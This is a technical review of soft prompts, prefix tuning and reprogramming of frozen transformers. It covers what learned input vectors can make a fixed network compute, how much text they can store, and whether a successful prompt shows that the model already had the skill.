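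How much we can learn from this depends on the coin. One target task was to predict the flips of a single coin that lands on one side 80% of the time. The best predictor can ignore earlier flips and give the same probabilities every time, so a prompt only has to make the network always output those probabilities. A coin that could be either of two kinds is harder to predict, because a good predictor has to use the earlier flips to work out which kind it is.

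Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved a much more general result. With a long enough soft prompt, a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function that doesn't change too abruptly. Their prompt makes the layer carry out kernel regression, an old statistical method that predicts the value at a point x by averaging known values yᵢ at nearby points xᵢ:

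prediction = Σ Kᵢ yᵢ / Σ Kᵢ, where Kᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The number h sets how quickly a known point loses influence with distance. Suppose the known values are 0 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 1, and h = 0.5. At x = 0.2 the two points have weights of 0.92 and 0.28, so the prediction is about 2.3.

Attention also computes a weighted average, with weights that are exponentials of scores. Expanding the square in Kᵢ gives three terms. One depends only on x and cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, and what remains of the exponent is

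x · xᵢ / h² − ‖xᵢ‖² / 2h².

This is a linear function of x plus a constant, which a frozen attention layer can produce as the score for a suitable prompt vector. Each prompt vector has to give the right score for every x and also contribute the value yᵢ. If x has m entries, that makes m + 2 linear equations. A layer with random weights and a width of at least m + 2 can satisfy them with probability 1. (Hsu and Lai also add a constant to all the prompt's scores, so that the attention x pays to itself becomes negligible.)

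The prompt is therefore a list of labelled examples, one per vector, encoded to suit the layer's particular random weights. All the information about the function comes from the data rather than the layer, so a successful soft prompt in this construction is clearly the result of new learning.

The drawback is that reducing the error requires a much longer prompt. For functions with a limited slope on a surface of D dimensions, the average squared error falls roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(2 + D)), where n is the number of prompt vectors. Halving the error takes about four times as many vectors when D = 2 and 64 times as many when D = 10.

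Hsu and Lai tested the method on noisy values of a function on a sphere, using layers of width 256. Their calculated prompts did almost exactly as well as ordinary kernel regression. When only the attention layer was random, prompts trained by gradient descent did slightly better than the calculated ones. When the input and output layers were random too, the calculated prompts still worked, but gradient descent learned nothing useful. Hsu and Lai attribute this failure to the scale of the random weights, which made the attention scores too large for training to work. Elsayed and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for their frames, but in this case good prompts were known to exist.

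### Width in place of training

Adjusting only the biases of a random network is another way to separate the effects of training from what the network's design allows. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) treats biases as constant inputs to the units, which makes them closely related to input programs. It describes unstructured random weights as arguably the worst case.

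Such a network can still be very expressive, because a wide enough random network with one hidden layer will contain near-copies of all the units of some smaller trained network. Giving those units the right biases and switching off the rest with large negative biases makes the random network approximate the trained one.

The required width can be enormous, however. If a random unit has ten weights and a one-in-ten chance of coming close enough on each, only about one unit in ten billion will come close enough on all of them. The real requirement may be much lower, because many imperfect units can together approximate a good one. But an input program can set all the first layer's biases separately, as in the theorem of Englert and Lazić, only if that layer has no more units than the input has values. A network wide enough for the argument about copies would usually have far too many units.

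At more realistic sizes, the random transformers needed extra width to make up for their untrained layers. At width 1,024 they matched fully trained networks on all four tasks. At width 16 they got only 1.3% of the remainders right, while fully trained networks of the same width got 97.2%. Zhong and Andreas suggest that training the two ends steers the network's activity into a few directions in which the random layers happen to compute the right thing, which is easier when there are many directions to choose from.

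To test this, they trained random transformers to imitate other small transformers. The error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32, even when the imitator was many times wider. Their measurements of the networks' internal activity fit the explanation less consistently. On the remainder task, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variation after the first layer of the random transformer and 22% in the fully trained one. On the task of finding a value, the random transformer had the lower figure, 30% compared with 84% in the trained one.

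Random transformers needed far more width to model language. On a collection of simple children's stories, one with a width of 512 and about 10 million trained parameters reached a loss of 2.64 per token. This is equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, compared with about four for the best fully trained models. Its stories were mostly grammatical but soon stopped making sense. A fully trained transformer did about as well with a width of 32 and 0.7 million trained parameters.

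## What soft prompts can and cannot make a language model do

A short soft prompt is often enough for a trained language model to do well on a new task. The limits of soft prompts come largely from how attention is computed.

### Prompts made of vectors

A language model looks up an embedding for each token, adds information about the token's position, and passes the resulting vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small network that processes each position separately.

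Prompt tuning puts trained vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the text, where a written prompt would put tokens. If embeddings have 1,024 entries, a soft prompt of 20 vectors contains 20,480 numbers, which gradient descent can set to any values, while each token in a written prompt has to use one of the model's existing embeddings.

Prefix tuning supplies separate learned vectors at every layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reports that learning vectors only at the input worked significantly worse. Performance improved as prefixes grew to about 200 vectors for summarising and 10 for turning tables into text, then fell slightly. The disadvantage of working only at the input seems to shrink in larger models. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that prompt tuning closed the gap with full fine-tuning as models grew.

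Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that written prompts, soft prompts and prefixes form a hierarchy. Any written prompt is also a soft prompt, made up of the embeddings of its tokens. Any soft prompt placed in front of the text is equivalent to a prefix whose deeper vectors are the ones the model computes at those positions. So if a prefix can't make the model do something, a soft prompt or written prompt can't either.

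### From image borders to WARP

Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021), in *WARP*, took the idea of a learned frame directly from Elsayed and colleagues. The name stands for "Word-level Adversarial ReProgramming". Their frozen network was RoBERTa, a model with 355 million weights that had learned to fill in blanked-out words. To classify a film review, the system inserts trained vectors before and after the review, together with a blank. RoBERTa computes an output vector f for the blank, and the system compares it with a trained vector v for each class:

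probability of class y = exp(v(y) · f) / Σ exp(v(c) · f)

The sum runs over all classes c. The inserted vectors are the input program, and the class vectors are the output mapping. The example stays unchanged, as in the 2018 experiments.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that many language tasks can be rewritten as filling in a blank, whereas it is not obvious why a border around an image should make a photograph classifier read digits. In their 2025 survey, Ye and colleagues count even ordinary written instructions as reprogramming, and treat the model as a platform that people program through its inputs.

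The parts correspond closely, but they act on the network differently:

| | Border around a picture | Soft prompt before a text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained numbers | Colour values outside or over the picture | Entries of the vectors at extra positions |
| Permitted values | Usually the range of real pixels | Any number |
| Same for every example | Yes | Yes |
| Contact with the example | Filters that cover both, or attention in a vision transformer | Attention, from the first layer on |
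| Equivalent change to the network | New biases in the first layer | A learned vector mixed into each attention head's output |
| Output mapping | Matched labels, class names or a trained layer | The model's own words, or trained class vectors |
| Cost | The picture often shrinks or loses its edges | Fewer positions remain for text |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also trained WARP's class vectors without any prompt, which shows how much the input program adds. They used GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks. In MNLI and RTE, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another; in SST, whether a film review is positive; and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical. The CoLA scores are correlations and the other individual scores are accuracies, all multiplied by 100 and measured on held-out examples.

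| Trained parts | Trained numbers | MNLI | RTE | SST | CoLA | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class vectors only | 3,072 | 70.9 | 72.2 | 89.8 | 32.8 | 72.4 |
| With 1 prompt vector | 4,096 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 93.8 | 46.1 | 78.8 |
| With 8 prompt vectors | about 11,000 | 87.6 | 72.9 | 95.4 | 57.4 | 82.1 |
| With 20 prompt vectors | under 25,000 | 88.2 | 75.8 | 96.0 | 60.6 | 84.8 |
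| All weights | 355 million | 90.2 | 86.6 | 96.4 | 68.0 | 88.9 |

(The counts of trained numbers are for tasks with three classes, the largest number in the collection.)

A single vector raised MNLI accuracy by 13 points. The vector is the same for every pair of sentences, so the frozen layers must be comparing the two sentences.

RTE has only 2,490 training examples, and prompts trained on them helped little. Starting from the vectors trained on MNLI's 392,702 examples raised accuracy from 75.8% to 86.3%. Training the vectors on MNLI therefore helped with RTE, a similar task.

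On the official test, WARP scored 81.6, more than any other entry that trained fewer than 25 million parameters. This comparison favors WARP because several of those entries used smaller or weaker models. A method that trains small extra layers inside the same RoBERTa model averaged 88.3 on the held-out examples, compared with 86.4 for the best version of WARP, though it trained 3 million parameters.

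### What a prefix does to an attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, frozen matrices turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The score s(i, j) is the dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j, up to a fixed scaling. The head turns the scores into weights and averages the values v(j):

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Z(i), where Z(i) = Σ exp(s(i, j))

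t(i) = Σ a(i, j) v(j)

Both sums run over the positions j. Now put one learned vector in front, at position 0. It adds a term to the denominator but leaves the scores between the text's own tokens unchanged. Write λ(i) for the share of attention that position i now gives to the prefix:

λ(i) = exp(s(i, 0)) / (exp(s(i, 0)) + Z(i))

The new weight on a text token is exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, 0)) + Z(i)), which equals (1 − λ(i)) a(i, j). The new output is therefore

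t′(i) = (1 − λ(i)) t(i) + λ(i) v(0).

Suppose two text tokens have attention scores whose exponentials are 3 and 1, and values of 10 and 2. Their attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 8. A prefix whose score has an exponential of 4 takes half of the attention, which leaves the tokens with weights of 0.375 and 0.125. The first token still gets three times as much attention as the second. If the prefix's value is 0, the output becomes 4.

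Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can only bias an attention head's output, not change the head's relative attention over the text. Training the model's weights can do both, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates this limit on prefixes with an example of six text tokens and four prefix tokens, in which the prefix multiplies the attention weights of all six text tokens by the same factor. It also stresses that the limit holds only within one layer.

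With a longer prefix, v(0) is replaced by p(i), a weighted average of the prefix's values. The query at position i sets the weights, so p(i) can differ between positions. "Bias" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since both the amount and the direction of the change can depend on the token. But p(i) depends on the text only through the query at that position, so a prefix can change how a head treats each token individually, but not how it combines the tokens with one another.

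A long enough prefix can push a head's output in any direction. In a model with 16 heads and vectors of 1,024 numbers, each head's output has 64 numbers, so the reasoning in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) implies that 64 prefix vectors are enough. Trained prefixes don't seem to use this freedom. Petrov and colleagues found that attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. They suggest that each prefix vector has to both attract attention and point in a useful direction, and that these demands conflict.

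### Outputs that no prompt can pull apart

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result: for a single transformer layer, under mild assumptions, there are two training examples that no soft prompt can fit, however long it is. The formula for t′ also explains this result.

The two example texts share a token. Suppose a head's output at this token is a single number, 0 in the first text and 4 in the second. In a single layer, the shared token has the same query in both texts, so p, the attention-weighted average of the prefix's values, is also the same. Adding the prefix moves each output toward p. If p = 2 and the prefix gets half the attention in both texts, the outputs become 1 and 3.

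However, no prefix can turn 0 and 4 into −1 and 5, because p would have to be both below −1 and above 5. A prefix also can't swap 0 and 4, because p would have to be both above 4 and below 0. Adding more vectors doesn't help, because their average at the shared token is still a single p.

Wang and colleagues built three such pairs of examples, using tokens with ten entries. Lengthening the prompt reduced the error only up to a point, but training the small network that follows the attention step reduced it almost to zero. So did LoRA, which adds a trained change to a frozen weight matrix and builds that change from two thin matrices to keep the number of trained values low.

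Another of their theorems shows that a one-layer model needs at least n prompt vectors, or n × d trained parameters, to memorise some sets of n examples. Here d is the number of entries in a token's vector, and n is smaller than d. LoRA can memorise n examples with a number of parameters that also grows like n × d, so the theorem leaves open whether prompts need more parameters than LoRA.

### Several layers

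Real language models have dozens of layers, and a prefix in one layer changes the inputs of the next. Petrov and colleagues worked out the effect for two attention layers with nothing in between. If the prefix took the shares λ(i) and λ(j) in the first layer, the score in the second becomes

s′(i, j) = λ(i)λ(j) c + λ(j)(1 − λ(i)) b(i) + λ(i)(1 − λ(j)) d(j) + (1 − λ(i))(1 − λ(j)) s(i, j).

Here c is a constant, b(i) depends only on the old output at position i, and d(j) depends only on the old output at position j. If all the shares are one half, the new score is a quarter of c + b(i) + d(j) + s(i, j). Suppose two tokens have old scores of 2 and 0, so that the first gets more attention. If d is 0 for the first and 4 for the second, the second token's new score is 0.5 higher than the first's, so the prefix has reversed their order.

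The bonus d(j) makes a token more attractive to every position equally, so it doesn't create a new rule for matching positions, such as "attend to other copies of the same number". Unequal shares allow somewhat more, and the small networks between attention layers in real models allow more again. The limit that is exact for one layer is therefore only a loose tendency in a deep model.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes in large language models changed attention patterns substantially, and more so the longer they were, but performed badly. It concludes that prefix tuning's poor performance is not due to an inability to affect attention. These results are consistent with the derivation, which rules out only changes to the ratios of attention among text tokens within one layer, given the same inputs to that layer.

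According to the paper, the prefix also loses influence as the text gets longer. Suppose the prefix's exponentials add up to 4 and each text token contributes 1. With four text tokens the prefix gets half of the attention, but with 396 it gets 1%. Raising the prefix's scores by about 4.6 would restore its half, which can be done by making its vectors larger. Wang and colleagues found that a measure of the soft prompt's size grew during training on the language model LLaMA 7B, until the loss levelled off. But giving the prefix more attention leaves less of what the head had extracted from the text.

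The effect of a soft prompt also depends on where its vectors are placed. In a left-to-right model, a prompt at the front can't attend to the text after it, so its vectors are the same for every text at every layer. In RoBERTa, attention runs both ways, so from the second layer on, WARP's prompt positions contain information about the text and can act as extra working space. The same is true of soft prompts placed after the text in a left-to-right model, and Petrov and colleagues note that their results don't necessarily cover that case.

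### Sorting and counting

Petrov and colleagues tested their account on small transformers trained on lists of numbers. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits, each from 0 to 7, into ascending order. The head attended first to the smallest digits and later to the larger ones. The researchers then tried to teach the model descending order.

Another model, with one layer and four attention heads, was trained on four tasks in equal proportions: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to every number and adding 2 to every number. The input didn't specify which task to do, so the model gave the right answer for any particular task about a quarter of the time. A deeper model trained on the same four tasks was then tested on two new ones. The first was to sort in ascending order and add 1 to every number. The second, called double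 histogram, was to replace each number with how often it occurs in the list, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

| Learned before freezing | Target task | Prefix vectors | Accuracy with a prefix (%) | Accuracy after changing weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting up | Sorting down | 1 | 0 | 85 |
| Four tasks | Any one of the four | 1 | 90 to 98 | High |
| Four tasks | Sorting up and adding 1 | 12 | 93 | – |
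| Four tasks | Double histogram | 12 | 1 | 92 (LoRA, different depth) |

In the second row, the prefix only has to select one of four tasks, which takes 2 bits. The four heads had specialised. One attended first to small numbers, one to large numbers, and two went through the list in order. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the heads compute all four solutions at once, in different parts of the internal vectors, and that the prefix's bias determines which one the next step uses. In support of this, the internal vectors formed a separate cluster for each prefix, while without a prefix they showed no sign of which task would follow.

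A prefix can do more than select an operation the model has already learned. With a prefix, a model could both sort and add 1, although it had learned the two operations only separately.

The double histogram is the hardest case to explain. Petrov and colleagues trained a prefix and LoRA with equal numbers of parameters on a four-layer model. LoRA reached 92% and the prefix 0%, so parameter count does not explain the gap. They attribute such failures to the need for new attention patterns. But they applied LoRA only to the small networks between the attention steps and left the attention matrices frozen, so the existing matrices were evidently good enough for counting once their inputs had changed in the right way. The prefix seems to lack a flexible enough way to change those inputs, although one can't rule out that a suitable prefix exists and training missed it.

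### Models built to be prompted

A different group of results appears to contradict all this, because it proves that prompts can make a fixed transformer compute practically anything. Petrov and colleagues give the simplest example themselves. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and suppose the model should answer token 1 with 3, token 2 with 1, and token 3 with 2. The soft prompt is one vector that lists the answers, each divided by the size of the vocabulary:

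(3/3, 1/3, 2/3)

A transformer can be built to read a soft prompt as a table that contains all knowledge of the task. It uses the input token to find the right entry and returns that entry as the answer. With three tokens, there are 27 possible rules for mapping inputs to answers. One prompt vector can specify any of them, while a single written token could select at most three. The attention pattern never has to change, because the frozen network only looks up entries in the table.

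Wang and colleagues extended this idea to continuous functions by rounding. If an input consists of three numbers between 0 and 1, and the system rounds each down to a multiple of 0.1, there are 1,000 possible inputs. Each input can have any of 1,000 outputs, so there are 1,000 to the power of 1,000 possible functions. A rounded prompt vector of three numbers can take 1,000 values, so specifying one function takes 1,000 prompt vectors, one for every possible input. With steps of 0.05, it would take 8,000. The frozen transformer has to be large enough to handle every combination of function and input, and greater precision requires a different, deeper one.

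*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) gives a more efficient construction. A single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere if each prefix vector stores one point and the function's value there. The head averages the stored values, giving more weight to points near the input, much like the kernel regression that Hsu and Lai later built from random weights. For functions that turn a sequence of T vectors into another sequence, the construction needs T + 2 attention layers, whatever the required precision.

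The price is the length of the prefix. Their upper limit grows with the permitted error ε like

ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²)

where m is the dimension of the sphere, which must be at least 8 for the proof. At m = 8 the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the limit by about 6 × 10^113. The number of trained weights one would normally expect to need grows like ε^−m, which is a factor of 256 for the same improvement. Petrov and colleagues caution that their limit may be far from tight.

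Some of these prompts would be far too long to use in practice. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calculates that one earlier construction would need a prompt longer than 10^(10^640) to memorise two pairs of inputs and outputs. A better-designed transformer can shorten the prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reduces its upper limit on prompt length by replacing the non-linear function in the first layer of an eight-layer transformer with one designed for approximation. But loose proofs don't fully explain the long prompts, because *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that the number of soft-prompt vectors a one-layer transformer needs to memorise any dataset must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

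*Ask, and it shall be given* proves the most general theorem, that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. This does not mean that the transformer already contains all those functions, just as a general-purpose computer can run any program without already containing it.

These theorems are compatible with the limit on attention heads because they prove only that a suitable transformer exists. Its weights are chosen so that the text tokens either never need to interact or interact in a way that suits every task. In the single-head construction, the weights stop different text tokens from attending to one another. Petrov and colleagues call the construction for general sequences "highly unlikely to occur" in a model trained on real data. They suggest that in ordinary models, prompts change how the network processes individual tokens, while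 attention patterns from earlier training combine information across tokens.

Hsu and Lai avoid this objection by using random weights, but their prompt vectors must get longer as the number of vectors increases. In their simplest setting, for functions with a limited slope on a two-dimensional surface, the length grows roughly with the square root of that number, though greater width reduces the length needed. An existence proof is also little evidence that training will find a suitable prompt. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a trained prefix on a randomly initialised GPT-2 barely beat always giving the most common answer.

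### How much text fits into one vector

All the constructions store the task in the prompt, so it matters how much a trained model can retrieve from a learned vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured this by training one vector for one text. They put the vector in front of the text and adjusted the vector until the frozen model predicted nearly every token correctly. The vector didn't need to generalise to any other text.

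A vector of d numbers with b bits each can specify at most d × b / log₂ V tokens from a vocabulary of V. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has vectors of 2,048 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the limit is about 1,931 tokens.

A model can predict part of an ordinary text without the vector, so the length of the text alone overstates how much information the vector contains. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the text. They also tested sequences of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, where knowledge of grammar or subject matter does not help. The table gives the longest texts for which the model predicted at least 99% of tokens correctly, and the average information gain.

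| Model | Tokens, books | Tokens, random words | Bits gained, books | Bits gained, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The largest model could recover 792 tokens of random words from a single vector. It could recover about twice as many tokens of prose, but the vector supplied nearly the same number of bits in both cases, so the extra length came from the model's ability to predict English. Fan fiction published after the models were trained gave almost the same results as the books, so the model was probably not reproducing memorised text.

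Frozen models can reproduce sequences of random words from a learned input. This is the clearest evidence in this literature that such an input can supply information the model didn't have, because no training text could have contained those sequences. How much text can be recovered still depends heavily on the frozen model. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both take 2,048-number vectors, but Llama recovered more than three times as many tokens of prose and twice as many random ones. Even Llama-3.1-8B used only about 7% of the 65,536 bits in its 4,096-number vector.

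Attention isn't essential for this kind of storage. Mamba-1.4B, a language model of a different design without attention, recovered 512 tokens from one vector.

The amount of text a soft prompt can hold grows almost in proportion to its number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. If the larger Llama scaled in the same way, 20 vectors could hold about 90,000 bits, enough to store the 67,349 yes-or-no labels in the SST training data. The comparison is rough because a prompt that used stored labels would also have to match each one to the right review, whereas reciting a text requires only one fixed sequence.

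### Exact recall and its side effects

Tarasov and colleagues found a flaw in how Kuratov and colleagues measured recall. The test gave the model the correct previous tokens at every step, even after a mistake. When the model had to continue from its own output, an early error could ruin everything after it. For texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.96% of tokens correctly under the original test, but only 40% on average when generating freely. The remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens, where they did the most damage.

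An alternative test trains the vector to reproduce one token perfectly, then two, and so on, until it can't add another within a fixed training budget. With Llama-3.1-8B, vectors reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error. A version that confined the search to fewer dimensions during training reached 1,697. These results show that the capacity is high, which the original test did not establish.

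Tarasov and colleagues also cut models down to their first few layers, trained them briefly to repair the cut, and measured capacity again. Qwen3-8B recovered 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. Retrieving a text evidently takes computation as well as storage. They write that capacity rises steadily with depth in every model family, but in their own figures SmolLM2-1.7B recovered 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24. The full model had not received the extra training, which may explain the difference.

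The vectors don't resemble a readable summary. For the same text, training runs with different step sizes produced equally good vectors that were far apart and nearly at right angles. A set of 256 directions that worked well for 50 texts allowed fewer than nine tokens on average for 50 new texts.

The model also could not make general use of the text it could recite. Tarasov and colleagues trained a vector to reproduce the opening text of each multiple-choice question, then put the vector in front of that text, leaving the usual input intact. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% (guessing would give 25%). On MMLU, a set of exam questions for which the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero. A random vector in the same place did little harm.

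The damage does not seem to be explained by the size of λ, the trained vector's share of attention, which was between 20% and 60% in some layers. The researchers blocked attention to the vector layer by layer and found that blocking it in the late layers, where it got the most attention, made almost no difference. Blocking it in the first several layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal, but also destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text.

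## Whether a successful soft prompt shows prior knowledge

A learned vector can make a frozen language model recite random words that no training text contained. When a learned prompt instead improves performance on a useful task, researchers often conclude that the model already had the skill. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) draws this conclusion about Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles pictures and text. The task was to locate objects in 20 unusual collections of images, such as aerial photographs and medical scans. For each collection, the researchers trained one to three vectors of 4,096 numbers on ten labelled images. The average score rose from 10.8 to 14.2 out of 100. LoRA also reached 14.2 at its best setting, but it trained 174.6 million numbers.

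### The argument from unchanged weights

The general argument is that a successful soft prompt must have brought out a skill the model already had, because training the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a frozen model could already do whatever it does under some input.

Training a soft prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but whether the model could already produce the behaviour depends on what "could" means. In one sense it trivially could, because an input that produces the behaviour existed before anyone found it. In that sense, Llama-3.1-8B could also already produce nearly any of the random word sequences that Kuratov and colleagues stored in vectors. Their list of 100,000 words allows 10^500 sequences of 100 words, so the model can't have learned them all in training.

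Written prompts have the same problem. A language model with its weights unchanged will correctly answer "Mrs Okafor's locker number is 4417. What is her locker number?" because it can copy the number from the prompt.

Untrained networks are another counterexample. If the second premise showed prior knowledge, the random attention layer in Hsu and Lai's proof would know, without any training, every function that some soft prompt can make it approximate.

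"Could" might instead mean that the model can do the task without an input that supplies the answers. That would be prior knowledge, but the second premise would then be false in general. Whether it holds for a particular prompt is what we want to find out.

### Room in the prompt and bits in the labels

A weaker version of the argument allows that a prompt can carry knowledge, but says that this one is too small to hold the skill. Take a soft prompt of 20 vectors, each with 4,096 values stored at 16 bits:

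20 × 4,096 × 16 = 1,310,720 bits

Suppose we trained the prompt on 100 examples with yes-or-no labels. The labels contain at most 100 bits of information about the answers, and the prompt's raw numbers could store 13,000 times that much. A model can't retrieve everything those numbers could store, but the experiments with stored text suggest that it can retrieve roughly 90,000 bits, which is still 900 times the most the labels could contain. The prompt is therefore large enough to hold all the information in the labels.

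The same numbers support a better argument for elicitation. If the model, the example texts, the prompt's starting values and every detail of training are fixed, only the labels can vary. There are 2^100 ways to label 100 examples, so training can produce at most 2^100 different prompts, far fewer than 1,310,720 bits could encode. If the skill takes far more than 100 bits to specify, most of it must have come from somewhere other than the labels.

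On average, a binary label can provide at most 1 bit about the underlying rule. Donoway and colleagues seem to deny this limit when they write that one binary label can provide many bits, which is true only of a surprising label. Suppose eight rules are equally likely, and only one of them gives "yes" for some input. A "yes" identifies the rule and provides 3 bits, but it comes up only one time in eight. A "no" eliminates one rule and provides about 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits.

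But the rest of the skill doesn't have to come from knowledge of the task. Even without labels, the texts contain information about what kinds of input occur. Trying 50 training settings and keeping the one that does best on a validation set can add as much as log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information from that set's labels. And if the examples fall into two well-separated groups, a simple learning method can classify them well from few labels without any knowledge of what the groups mean.

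Longer answers also supply more than one bit each. In the experiments on locating objects, each answer includes the position of a box. If each of its four coordinates can take 1,000 values, a box supplies up to 40 bits, and 50 boxes supply 2,000. The average prompt had 7,168 numbers, or room for about 115,000 bits. So the images were probably the tighter limit here too, which would help to explain why LoRA gained nothing on average from training 24,000 times as many numbers. (The equal averages hide large differences. On aerial images LoRA scored 20.2 and the soft prompts 9.0.)

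### Reused features and known answers

Defenders of the elicitation argument can reply that trained networks are usually easier to reprogram than random ones, and that when training helps, the prompt must be using something the network learned. *Probing via Prompting* provides unusually clear evidence of this for language. It trained prefixes on GPT-2, with 117 million weights, for five tasks about the grammar and meaning of sentences, then repeated the training on a copy with random weights. It also trained probes, which are small networks that classify words or phrases from GPT-2's internal vectors.

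The last row of the table is a control task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced such tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence, so "table" might always be an adverb. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Prefix, trained GPT-2 | Prefix, random GPT-2 | Probe, trained GPT-2 | Probe, random GPT-2 | Always the commonest answer |
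|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3 | 13.1 | 94.0 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
| Kind of phrase | 86.7 | 36.0 | 82.1 | 45.2 | 35.7 |
| Kind of name | 93.8 | 15.9 | 88.4 | 35.9 | 15.9 |
| Role in the sentence | 85.5 | 33.4 | 84.1 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| Same person or thing? | 90.5 | 78.3 | 87.1 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Arbitrary part of speech | 74.5 | 7.7 | 69.6 | 45.7 | 6.6 |

The prefix almost completely failed on the random network, so a prefix can't learn these tasks with just any network behind it. But GPT-2 can't have learned the arbitrary parts of speech in its earlier training, because the researchers made them up. They must have come from the examples used to train the prefix, which still reached 74.5% on the trained network. The trained network scored 81 points higher than the random one on the real parts of speech and 67 points higher on the arbitrary ones, so most of its advantage remains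 even when it can't have learned the answers beforehand.

GPT-2 had presumably already learned to recognise the same word in different sentences, which lets a prefix attach a label to that word. This reusable feature makes many tasks easier to learn, including ones nobody had thought of when the model was trained. But a model has the target skill only if its earlier training already determined the answers, so that the prompt just has to indicate which question to answer.

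The researchers conclude that prompting learns little on its own, and they treat the high control score as a problem with control tasks. The score does depend on the model as well as the probe. But a soft prompt always works through a model, so to judge whether it elicits prior knowledge, we need to know how much the prompt and model can learn together, which was a lot when the model was a trained GPT-2.

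### What control tasks measure

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its real-task score could have come largely from memorising words.

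Low selectivity doesn't show that the model lacked the information. Both probes used the same internal vectors, and the linear one got almost the same accuracy with much less ability to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised the larger probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points while accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

High selectivity can also mislead. A prompt may be bad at memorising thousands of separate words but good at learning a short rule from examples. It will then do well on a real task with a short rule and badly on the control, even if the rule came entirely from the training data. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best method for a control task is pure memorisation. A control task gives "love" a single label, although in real English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),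 a survey of interpretability research, still takes high selectivity to indicate that the model's internal features encode the property.

A control task for a soft prompt should be about as complicated as the real task. It should use the same texts, model, prompt length and number of labels, but assign the labels by an arbitrary rule that also applies to new texts. If a trained prompt can make the model follow such a rule, success on the real task is weak evidence of prior knowledge.

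### Facts that a prompt can guess

Facts seem to be a safer test, since learning where Dante was born tells you nothing about where John Donne was born. The LAMA benchmark tests factual knowledge with sentences such as "Dante was born in", followed by a blank. It has up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as birthplace or manufacturer. With handwritten sentences, BERT gets 31.1% right. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) replaced the handwritten words with learned vectors. They trained the vectors on up to 1,000 other facts for each relation, with 200 of them held out to check progress. Accuracy rose to 48.6%, which could mean that BERT knew about half as many facts again as the handwritten sentences had revealed.

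Zhong and colleagues measured how well simple methods could predict the test facts from the training facts, without BERT. Always giving the most common answer for each relation got 17.3% right. For example, 60% of the people in the data have French as their native language, and 72% of the places are in Antarctica. A Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word in a name appears with each answer, got 24.6% right. It learned that anything with "football" in its name is likely to belong to FIFA, and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

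The researchers then trained prompts on a BERT with random weights, and on one where only the word embeddings were random. The prompts produced some correct answers in both cases, largely by making the network give the most common answer. Since the fully random network contained no facts, its correct answers must have come from the prompts' training data.

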